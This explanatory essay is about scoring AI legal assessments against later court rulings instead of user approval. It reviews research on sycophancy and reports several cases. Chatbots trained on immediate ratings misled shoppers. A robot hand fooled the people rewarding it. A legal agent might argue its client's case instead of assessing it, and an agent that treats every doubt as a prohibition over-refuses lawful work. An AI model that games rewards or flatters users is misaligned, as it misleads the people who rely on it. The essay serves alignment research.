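# Training AI legal judgment on court and regulator rulings instead of user approval

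## Legal judgment as something an AI can be rewarded for

People ask AI systems whether their plans are legal. Developers train these systems partly by reward, scoring each answer and pushing the system towards the kinds of answers that score well. If the score reflects how much people like an answer, the system may learn to tell users that their plans are legal. A proposed remedy is to base the score on later decisions by courts and regulators, which don't depend on what the user wants to hear.

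Suppose a delivery company asks an AI whether its drivers count as independent contractors. The company hopes for a yes, because the law generally entitles employees, but not contractors, to a minimum wage and overtime pay. Suppose also that a court would agree with the company with probability 0.35, meaning that of a hundred companies alike in everything the AI knows about them, about 35 would win. An honest answer is "probably not, though you have a real chance", because a plain yes or no would mislead the company.

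### How a reward changes a model

A large language model produces text roughly one word at a time, computing a probability for every word that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a person or a program scores them, and the training software changes the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model is given no explanation of why an answer scored well. Over many rounds, it learns to produce whatever kinds of answers score well, whether or not the trainers intended them.

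For a sum or a piece of code, software can often check the answer and compute the score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this with fields where nobody can check quality directly and where developers still rely mostly on feedback from people or from another AI. A second model, the reward model, often supplies the score there. It learns from pairs of answers in which a rater has marked the better one, commonly through the Bradley–Terry formula:

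P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

R_A and R_B are the rewards for the two answers. If raters prefer "yes, they are contractors" to "probably not" four times out of five, the formula gives "yes" a reward about 1.4 points higher, without using the 0.35, and training pushes the model towards that answer.

An approval reward is a signal based on how much a user or rater likes an answer at the time. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) describes an OpenAI experiment in which people rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people giving the rewards.

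Experts can grade the answers instead, or a model can grade them using a rubric, which is a checklist written by experts. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, built rubrics for Chinese legal answers that cover style, the necessary elements (parties, facts, statutes, decision) and the chain of reasoning. They included more than the conclusion because a model can get it right while citing the wrong statute or omitting a decisive fact, and a reward for the final answer alone would miss those errors. For the delivery company, a rubric might check whether the answer considered who sets the drivers' hours and who owns the vans. However, a language model grades the elements without a reference answer, so even the mark for the decision depends on the model's own assessment of what a good conclusion is.

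The method picks out better answers. When Cai and colleagues used their reward model for legal elements to choose among answers from several models, the average score on those tasks was 66.3, compared with 49.6 for the models' average. But Skywork-Qwen, a general-purpose reward model, reached 68.0, so the legal rubrics had no clear advantage on that test. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) now provides a benchmark for legal reward models.

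A score can also come from a later event, in which case it is called an outcome reward. When a tribunal rules on the drivers' status two years later, the trainers compare the ruling with the probability the AI gave at the start. Neither the company's initial disappointment nor a grader's taste in legal prose affects this score.

### Assessing, arguing and acting

The company wants an assessment of how a court would treat these drivers. If a driver had already sued, the company would instead want its lawyer to make the best honest case for contractor status. Even with an excellent brief, a case with a 35 percent chance of winning loses about two times in three. Rewarding wins would therefore penalize good advocacy in weak cases and reinforce mediocre work in strong ones. Trainers could correct for the strength of each case, but they would first need a sound assessment of it.

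Whether to go ahead with the contracts is a separate decision, which depends on the back pay the company would owe if it lost and on what the drivers would go without in the meantime. A ruling against the company would show that the arrangement was unlawful, at least in that court's view, but neither a loss nor a lucky win would show whether taking a known risk had been reasonable. So a ruling can be used to score the assessment clearly, but it is a poor measure of the brief or the business decision.

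Lawyers keep these roles apart through training and professional rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to comply with the law, gives the example of a lawyer who must work out what she owes to her client, her firm and the legal system, and then avoid conflicts between them. A single score for "helpful legal answer" does not separate these roles.

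That matters most when nobody reads the assessment, because nobody can ask for a second opinion before the AI acts on it. Suppose the company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to sign up two hundred drivers on contractor agreements. The agent's developers have instructed it not to carry out unlawful plans, so before it sends any contracts it has to judge whether its principal, the company it acts for, may lawfully do this. The agent can finish the job only if it decides the plan is lawful. If training rewarded finished jobs and satisfied principals, it also rewarded that decision, and the agent may argue the company's case when it should be assessing it.

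Too much caution is also harmful, because an agent that treats every doubt as a prohibition will refuse plenty of lawful work. With a sound estimate of 0.35, the agent has better options, such as checking with the company. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, sometimes requires human agents to do this.

### What courts and regulators produce

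A dispute reaches a court when someone files a claim, alleging facts and asking for a remedy under a legal rule. A driver might claim two years of unpaid overtime. At almost any point the parties can settle by agreeing on terms, usually a payment, and the court then never decides who was right. The court can also dismiss the claim, sometimes for a reason that leaves the main question open, such as that the driver sued the wrong company or sued too late. Otherwise the court decides the claim in a judgment. The loser may appeal to a higher court, which can reverse the result. The reasoning of higher courts becomes precedent, which the courts below them must follow in similar cases. Regulators such as labour and tax authorities also issue formal decisions, and a company that disagrees with one can usually challenge it in court. "Ruling" here means any formal decision on a legal question by a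 court, tribunal or regulator.

*In re M&T Bank Corporation ERISA Litigation*, a 2018 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, arose from a suit that employees of the bank filed in May 2016. They alleged that the bank and the people running its retirement plan had put the bank's own expensive, poorly performing funds in the plan. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit. At that stage, a judge must accept the alleged facts as true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

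In September 2018, 28 months after the suit began, the court dismissed the claims for breach of fiduciary duty against the bank itself. A fiduciary is someone legally obliged to act in another's interest, and the employees had argued that the bank was answerable as one because its board appointed the committee in charge of the plan. Courts in that part of the country reject this argument, and the judge followed them, while noting that some courts elsewhere accept it. Claims against other defendants went ahead. The parties later settled the employees' central complaint, that the plan's managers had breached their duties. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR, in *M&T Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million to Settle Self-Dealing Suit*, put the proposed payment at $20.85 million.

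### Nay's proposal and the fiduciary-duty study

The idea of training AI on court and regulator rulings owes much to John Nay of CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. *Law Informs Code*, which first circulated in 2022, starts from a problem familiar to contract lawyers, that nobody can write down in advance what should happen in every situation. Legislators and drafters cope by using broad standards such as "reasonable", and judges work out what these mean case by case. Nay wanted AI developers to use what the judges had worked out. He argued that ordinary human feedback ultimately rests on "unsubstantiated human judgments", whereas law has "verifiable resolutions" from court opinions or, failing that, from legal experts.

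The article also recommends rewards from practising attorneys, who, like any expert graders, may be wrong. Its goal was much broader than honest legal advice: AI systems were to learn from law how to treat the people they serve and everyone else they affect. Using rulings to score legal assessments is a narrower plan and easier to test.

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, January 2023) was a first test of court opinions as raw material. The legal data company Fastcase exported more than 18,000 opinions from American federal district and state courts, dated 2018 to 2022, that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed the subject most extensively. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, then rewrote each opinion as a series of steps. Each step had a state (the circumstances), an action (what someone did) and a "legal reward" (positive, negative or unsure,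 depending on how the court viewed the action for that party). The model then reviewed its output, and Nay dropped the opinions for which this review showed low confidence in the result. Just over 500 remained, with a median of seven steps each.

For the test, models saw only the state and the action and had to supply the legal reward. Nay counted only steps labeled positive or negative, so that always giving the same answer would have scored about 50 percent.

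| OpenAI model | Accuracy | Accuracy where stated confidence was high |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | no confidence scores |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 81% |

Nay took the rise as a sign that models' understanding of legal standards would keep improving as the models did. Those models are long obsolete. The figures were also weaker evidence than they look, because the model with the top score had written the labels and a planned check by paralegals was still under way. Curie may have scored 27 percent partly because it could answer "unsure", which never counted as correct.

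The study's one long printed example raises a more basic problem. It concerns M&T Bank's retirement plan, and its wording matches the 2018 order almost phrase for phrase. One action reads "M&T Bank failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and its label is "negative". The word "failed" reveals the label. The label is also doubtful, because the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York had not found that anyone failed to monitor anything. The court was repeating allegations that it had to accept for the time being, and it dismissed the monitoring claim against the bank. A reward based on that label would have taught a model that the court had condemned conduct on which it had not yet ruled.

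Nay tested how well existing models guess these labels but did not train any model on them. Nay proposes "reinforcement learning with legal feedback" as a next step. Kolt and colleagues, who cite Nay's 2022 article among the early proposals in their field, observe that most evaluations still measure skill at legal tasks and few measure whether a system complies with the law when it acts.

### The proposal in its strict form

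If the proposal is applied only to assessments, each question specifies the facts, the legal claim and the body that would decide it, since the M&T order shows that courts in different places can disagree about the same rule. Using only information available at the time, the model estimates the probability that this body would accept the claim, and the trainers store that estimate. When the body rules, they record a label of 1 if it accepted the claim and 0 if it did not. They then compute the reward from only the probability and the label, using a formula that gives honest estimates the highest average reward. Users can still reward clarity and tact, but their approval does not affect the probability. Trainers can also use old disputes if neither the question nor the model's memory reveals how they ended.

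Training on rulings still raises three doubts. First, the M&T suit took more than two years to produce a decision on whether it could proceed, and the model's answer can't be scored until a ruling comes. Second, drivers who never sue and companies that settle leave no label, so a model that learns from the remaining disputes may misjudge ordinary businesses. Third, if the judges in some district regularly misapplied the test for contractors, an outcome reward would train the model to expect the mistake. That forecast would help a company decide whether to settle, but it would be a much worse guide for an agent that has to establish what its principal may lawfully do.

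## How user approval distorts legal assessments

Waiting years for a ruling is worthwhile only if user approval, which arrives within seconds, teaches a model something wrong. The delivery company can't check the AI's reading of employment law, but it knows at once whether it likes the answer. If it gives a hopeful yes the higher rating, training teaches the model to favor that answer for other users who want their plans to be legal. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model fitting its answers to what the user believes or wants.

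Users could prevent this by giving flattering answers lower ratings, but they often fail to recognise flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. An assessment that confirms what the company already thought may look fair to it.

The company's ratings can mislead even if the company isn't vain. Suppose the contractor agreements would save it $300,000 if a court upheld them and cost it $500,000 if a court did not. If p is the probability of winning, the plan is worth 300,000p − 500,000(1 − p) dollars on average. A manager who has just read a confident yes may put p at 0.9, which makes the plan look worth $220,000. At the true probability of 0.35, it loses $220,000 on average. An honest answer would lead the company to drop the plan and neither gain nor lose money, so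 a manager who rates advice by how much it seems likely to help will sincerely prefer the bad advice.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this in general terms. Let s stand for the possible states of the world (a court would call the drivers employees, or it would not) and U for how well the user does:

value the user expects = Σ b(s | answer) × U(s, action)

value in hindsight = Σ P(s) × U(s, action)

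In the upper line, b is what the user believes after reading the answer. In the lower line, P is a probability that the answer can't influence. A model can raise the upper value by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the lower value only by helping the user act well.

### Satisfied shoppers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on each kind of value. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers choosing among three products. Only the chatbot could see the table of prices and eight features for each product. A shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to rely on the chatbot to learn which ones had it.

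Utility was 0 for a shopper who bought nothing and −1 for one who bought a product without the required feature. For a shopper who bought a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,800 when the cheapest suitable set cost $900 scored 0.5.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the shoppers and supplied the feedback by picking the better of two conversations. For one training set it chose right after the conversations, and for the other it chose after receiving a simulated consequence, such as the shopper discovering that the new television lacked 8K. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. The researchers then trained small open models on these choices with two common methods, PPO and DPO. PPO first builds a reward model from the comparisons and then trains the chatbot to score well on it, while DPO trains the chatbot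 directly on the comparisons.

| Training of Llama-2-7B on shopping | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, ratings after simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, ratings after simulated consequences | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, user satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated shoppers bought something that lacked what they needed. In one example, this chatbot told a shopper that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. Liang and colleagues found the same gap between satisfaction and utility when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

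Next, 200 people shopped in ten scenarios using one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement for a product, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. All participants also gave a second rating after this stage.

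| Model trained on | First rating | Second rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated consequences | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between its users' first ratings and their utility. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest model.

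This is the clearest evidence that training on user approval can teach a model to mislead people who can't check its claims, but it comes from shopping, restaurants and courses, and a model simulated the consequences used in training. Legal consequences would be harder to simulate. A simulator can check a table of features to see whether a television has 8K resolution, but it would have to forecast what a court would decide about the drivers, which is the task the trainers want to teach.

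A poor simulator may still help. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small model to simulate consequences, PPO training still produced a utility of 0.12. The small model's mistakes didn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gained nothing by overselling. Training on real later events removes both the simulator and the rating. Removing the rating matters in law because a client who received a sound assessment and then lost might well rate it poorly.

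### The client's story in a legal consultation

Clients leave out facts and often have their own theory about the law. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this problem from 461 court cases, 264 Chinese and 197 American. Twenty-five legal experts wrote two accounts of the facts of each case, one as the client believes them and one as the court recorded them. The two accounts conflict on about two thirds of the facts.

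In one case, a factory worker signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on the day of leaving hospital. A later examination found a lasting disability, for which the law provided much more. The worker believed the agreement was invalid because the factory had applied pressure. The appeal court rejected that argument but revoked the agreement as grossly unfair, because the worker had signed before anyone assessed the disability. A good lawyer would look for this stronger argument instead of adopting the client's theory.

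In the test, an AI plays the lawyer and interviews a simulated client who knows only their own version of events. After at most ten turns, the AI writes a memo, which a panel of AI judges compares with the court's version. Zhang and colleagues had legal experts check 422 of the panel's decisions, and they agreed with 95.5 percent.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning, the highest of 26 models. It identified 84 percent of the facts but treated only 58 percent of them as the court's record required. Zhang and colleagues interpret gaps like this as a legal form of sycophancy. They argue that a model accepts the client's version as its premise and then uses real legal knowledge to support it. The resulting memo looks professional and may contain no invented facts.

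The best example is an employee who claimed a larger year-end bonus, saying the employer had wrongly treated them as an accountant when they were a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about the contract, the salary records and the change of job. Its memo covered 95 percent of the facts and received full marks for sticking to what the client had said. But Claude treated a figure on a pay slip as strong evidence that the employer had acknowledged a debt, without first establishing whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. The memo scored 0.1 for its handling of the facts and zero on the legal issues. The employee would have left the consultation with a plan for pursuing a claim that would probably have failed.

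These failures are serious, but the scores don't show how much of them comes from sycophancy. A model that misunderstands bonus law, or loses track of a date halfway through the interview, also picks up facts and then mishandles them. Models did worst with clients who deferred to the lawyer or said little. Clients who challenged the lawyer lowered performance much less, though a sycophantic model would presumably give way to them first. Poor interviewing explains that pattern at least as well as sycophancy does. The benchmark also tests finished models, so it can't show whether rewarding user approval in training caused the behaviour.

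To isolate the effect of the client's side on a model's answer, a researcher would run the same dispute twice and change only who is asking. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design for 60 everyday disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner. Each dispute appears with the user on either side and in either order, which gives 240 prompts with otherwise identical text. Nobody appears to have run DLawBench's cases this way, but a researcher could easily ask about the drivers once for the company and once for a driver. If the model puts the company's chance of winning at 60 percent when the company asks and 35 percent when the driver asks, the 25-point difference measures the distortion.

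The distortion may be a softened answer, which is harder to spot than a switch from no to yes. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares what seven models concluded when they judged a situation independently with what they told the user. They almost never went from disagreement to full agreement. But Llama-3.3-70B softened 46.8 percent of its disagreements into partial agreement, and it turned 39.5 percent of its partial agreements into full ones. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 13.2 and 9.6 percent. GPT-5 often switched to taking no position. These were not legal questions, but a similar shift in a legal assessment could turn "probably not" into "there are good arguments on both sides" and lead a hopeful company to go ahead.

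Clients may also bring a statute or a case that seems to support them. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that models often followed misleading legal authorities placed in the prompt, and that larger models were worse at resisting them. A model could learn to defer to official-looking sources without being rewarded for pleasing users. Even so, a company that pastes in a favourable but irrelevant judgment may get the assessment it wanted.

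### Taking a side, in machines and in lawyers

A model can also slant a legal text because someone asked it to. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) had two models summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Each model wrote as a judge, as a lawyer for each side and with no assigned role. Half the decisions were criminal cases, where the two lawyers were the prosecutor and the defence attorney.

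In a preliminary test, another model scored the summaries by OpenAI's o1 for bias from 0 to 10, based on what they left out compared with an expert summary from a Swiss law blog. When o1 wrote as a judge, its summaries averaged about 6.5. Writing as a defence attorney added 0.48 points, and writing as a lawyer in a private dispute added 0.50 or 0.57, depending on the side. Writing as a prosecutor added only 0.15, perhaps because the prompt reflected Swiss prosecutors' duty to consider evidence on both sides.

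Three annotators with Swiss legal training also read summaries of ten cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries to favour the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. The automated count of favourable and unfavourable facts showed a less clear slant. Defence summaries included favourable facts at a rate only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, and the gap was slightly larger in summaries written with no role. Much of the slant the annotators noticed may therefore lie in the framing and the arguments.

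The models weren't sycophantic in the strict sense, because they were following prompts that told the defence attorney to argue for the client and rebut the other side. Cho and colleagues worry that a model could infer from earlier conversations that it is talking to a defence lawyer, and then slant a summary that the lawyer expected to be neutral. They didn't test this, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar outside law by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message designed to invite agreement. Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction, rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus.

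Human advisers are biased too, so a company that consults its own lawyer instead of an AI still faces this problem. Cho and colleagues draw on research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting the conclusion one wants. People in legal roles read the same facts differently depending on which side they are on, and they find evidence more credible when it helps their side.

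The same research is relevant to Nay's suggestion that practising attorneys could supply the rewards. Attorneys know far more law than the company does, so they would catch many favourable answers that are plainly wrong. But if they imagine themselves advising the company as they grade, they may share its hope for a favourable answer. Trainers could reduce this risk by hiding which side asked the question.

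### Where the tendency comes from

The argument so far is based on the assumption that approval rewards make models sycophantic. Developers usually train a model in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate written examples of good answers. Most developers introduce rewards only after these stages, when they train the model on people's preferences between answers.

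*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine model-benchmark comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

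The most striking jump was in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. During supervised fine-tuning, the share of its answers to open-ended requests for advice that emotionally validated the user rose from 18.9 to 80.9 percent. The 18.9 percent figure is misleadingly low because the version just before fine-tuning answered in raw reasoning text, and Yang and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the others. The original pre-trained model scored 36.9 percent, so a fairer estimate of the rise is 44 percentage points. Preference training then lowered the share slightly, to 75.6 percent.

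A model can also validate someone's feelings without misjudging their case, just as a lawyer can sympathise with the injured worker and still say that the invalidity argument is weak. Another benchmark is closer to legal assessment. It measures how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one on a mathematical or medical question when the user objects.

| Model | Pre-trained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
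|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

All three models gave in most often before helpfulness training, and preference training made two of them less likely to give in. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that user approval created the problem.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. Larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the text used for supervised fine-tuning, so a small model could pick up habits that the larger models had learned from approval. The three models are also small, and the developers of larger ones seldom release the intermediate versions needed for the same test.

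A second way to look for the source is to examine the preferences directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did this with three large collections of human choices between answers. They scored how far each answer agreed with the user and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right.

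The exception matters for legal advice. When users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two answers, made an invalid claim about morality or their dealings with other people, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer. In Community Alignment, a collection from paid or recruited annotators in five countries, it was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable answer. A company asking whether it may call its drivers contractors is more like the Arena voter, because both are judging answers to their own questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these choices, so their results don't show how much sycophancy such a gap would produce.

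The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that ordinary preference data is a weaker source of sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' finding that chatbots learned to mislead most of their customers, because those chatbots trained on a narrow task in which they had information the customers lacked and optimism led directly to a sale and a good rating. Many questions in general preference data don't meet these conditions. Legal advice to a hopeful client is probably closer to the shopping experiment, although nobody has yet tested this by training a model on clients' ratings of legal assessments.

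### What a different reward could reach

If much of the tendency is in place before reward training begins, removing user approval from the reward would leave most of it intact, and a reward based on rulings would have to train it out. This looks feasible for the estimated probability of winning. A model that gives a 90 percent chance to plans that win 35 percent of the time will keep scoring badly, whether it learned its optimism from users' ratings or from its pre-training text.

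However, the improvement may not spread beyond the forecasts, because rewarding correct answers on one kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee candour on another. OLMo 3's last stage of training rewarded answers that software could verify, so approval played no part. Yet that stage raised the model's tendency to side with users' stated opinions by 11.7 percentage points, far more than preference training had. A similar stage had little effect on this tendency in Tülu 3.

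The explanation that accompanies the forecast is a weak point for the same reason. If users still reward clarity and tact, a model could report an honest 35 percent but add so much encouragement that the company takes the answer as a yes. Having an AI grade the explanation doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for 20 admirable-sounding values, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophantic answers. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training on criteria that promoted these values, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for criteria that promoted their opposites. The difference is modest, but it appeared for all 20 values. Trainers who let either users or an AI grade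 the explanation would need to check separately that it conveys the same risk as the number.

Models can remove some of the distortion without any new reward. In the experiment with everyday disputes, two models could ask a copy of themselves that didn't know which side the user was on. They mostly accepted the copy's decision, which brought their answers into line with those of a model that had never known the user's side. An AI adviser could do the same for the delivery company by first asking a copy of itself how a court would classify these drivers, without revealing who wants to know.

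Hiding the client's identity doesn't correct the client's facts, though, and a reward based on rulings won't teach a model to question them if every training question comes with a neutral statement of what happened. A model could forecast very well on such questions and still accept whatever the company says about who sets the drivers' hours. To fix this, the questions would have to contain the client's own account, with its omissions, and let the model ask for more information before it gives a probability. DLawBench's paired versions show that experts can reconstruct such accounts from published judgments. A model that accepted the employee's story about the bonus would then forecast a likely win and be penalized because the employee lost.

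## Turning a ruling into a reward

A judgment is many pages of prose, but training software needs a number. Trainers have to decide which question the judgment is used to answer and how many points each forecast of that answer earns. Mistakes in either decision can bring back the optimism that training on rulings was supposed to remove.

### From a dispute to a training step

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on any event whose result later becomes public, such as a court decision. For the delivery company, the trainers would first write a question that a ruling can settle, such as "Will the court hold by the end of 2028 that these drivers were independent contractors?" They would then set an information cutoff and show the model nothing from after that date. The model gets the contracts, the parties' accounts and the law as it stood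 that day. If the trainers use an old dispute, the ruling must also be newer than the model's pre-training text. Researchers use the term "leakage" for anything that gives away the result.

The model then writes several answers to the same question, each ending in a probability. A separate model, the resolver, reads the later documents and records the label, which is 1 if the company won and 0 if it lost. *Future-as-Label* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the resolver and dropped any question it couldn't settle with high confidence. The resolver could misread a document, but it never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't raise its score by influencing it. Labels based on court rulings would need closer checking. Nay's labels recorded an allegation against M&T Bank as a finding, and an automatic resolver could repeat that mistake thousands of times.

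Finally, the software scores each forecast and compares the score with the group's average. Training makes forecasts that beat the average more likely and the others less likely. This comparison is the core of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Suppose the model gives the delivery company four different forecasts, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the label. The table shows how far each forecast's reward is above or below the group's average.

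| Forecast | If the company loses | If the company wins | Average when 35% of such companies win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.22 | −0.30 | +0.04 |
| 0.35 | +0.14 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| 0.50 | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| 0.80 | −0.38 | +0.30 | −0.14 |

Training favors the 0.20 forecast most if this company loses and the 0.80 forecast most if it wins. It never favors the correct forecast most in a single case, only on average and by a small margin, so the method needs many rulings.

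The reward also reinforces the reasoning that led to each forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewarding a model on a single result can teach it to rationalize that result. An answer that reached 0.20 by misreading the contract would still be reinforced when the company lost.

One ruling can be used to score several forecasts. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model search for news and forecast the same event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. This worked better than using one date per event. In a suit like the one against M&T Bank, the model could make a forecast when the employees filed, another when the bank asked for dismissal and a third just before the decision. These forecasts would share one label, though, so the model would learn less from them than from three separate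 suits.

Ye and colleagues also split a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it had. An adviser that never asks who sets the drivers' hours has an information gap. Either gap lowers the score, so training can teach a model to ask questions or search if it is allowed to.

Repeating disputes to make up for a shortage of rulings can teach the model the results themselves, which is why Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) avoided repetition in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. For live disputes, *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores each forecast and the searches behind it, then fills in the reward when the result arrives.

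### Results on news events

*Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 5,120 questions, with four forecasts for each. One of its two tests used 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. It measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bands and averaging the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

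| Forecaster on Metaculus questions | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.2472 | 0.2175 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.2390 | 0.2289 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.2111 | 0.1905 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.1793 | 0.1042 |

Training cut the Brier score by 27 percent and roughly halved the calibration error. But before training, Qwen3-32B was hardly better than a forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything, which scores 0.25.

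The training questions were about general news such as politics, economics and company announcements, and they resolved within days or weeks. Forecasting whether a minister will resign takes little of the statutory reading that the drivers' case requires. The study shows that training on later events can make a model's forecasts better calibrated, but not how well this works for law. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the method, although they released their data and the trained model for others to check.

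### Why honesty earns the best average score

Let p be the probability the model states and y the label. The Brier score is (p − y)². If the company's true chance of winning is q, the score averages

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can't change the last term, which reflects how uncertain the case is. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the model gets its lowest average score by stating the true chance. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If q = 0.35, answering 0.35 gives an expected Brier score of 0.2275, while answering 0.80 to please the user gives 0.43.

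Even the honest score is only a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. A legal forecaster may score badly because its cases are close, so trainers should compare forecasters only on the same cases.

*Future-as-Label* used the log score as its reward. This is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so it is ln p if the company won and ln(1 − p) if it lost. Its average is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also highest at p = q. In the drivers' case, the honest forecast averages −0.65 and the flattering one −1.12.

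The two scores differ most when a forecast is nearly certain and wrong. If the model gives the company a 99.9 percent chance of winning and the company loses, the Brier score is close to 1, its worst possible value. The log score is −6.9 and would fall without limit as the forecast approached certainty. *Future-as-Label* therefore kept all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999.

Simpler rewards fail because they teach the model to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose the model's reward were the probability it had given to the actual result. If the company's true chance is 35% and the model puts it at p, the average reward is 0.35p + 0.65(1 − p), or 0.65 − 0.30p, which is highest at p = 0. The model would learn to tell the company that it had no chance. *SanSi* (2026) explains that a plain reward for correct answers has the same effect, because the model does best by putting all its probability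 on the most likely answer.

### Small changes that spoil the incentive

A developer might want forecasts that are accurate but also popular, and add a little approval to the reward. Suppose users like an answer more the higher the probability it gives them, so that approval adds λp, where λ is the weight on pleasing them. The expected reward becomes

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q) + λp

Its slope with respect to p is −2(p − q) + λ, which is zero at

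p = q + λ/2

With λ = 0.3, the best answer for the delivery company moves from an honest 0.35 to 0.50. The exaggeration lowers the model's accuracy score by 0.0225 but adds 0.045 in approval. The shift is the same for every plan until the forecast reaches 1, so a plan with a 5 percent chance would get a forecast of 20 percent. With the log score, forecasts shift less at the extremes. The same bonus would move 0.35 to about 0.42 and 0.05 to about 0.07.

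If a bonus doesn't depend on the probability a model states, the model still does best by stating that probability honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves this for a model that answers a question and states its confidence, with a bonus for a correct answer. By the same reasoning, users can reward a clear or tactful explanation, provided that a higher forecast doesn't earn a higher rating. But a client who hopes to win may well find a more optimistic answer clearer. Trainers could avoid this problem by comparing ratings only among answers that give the same probability.

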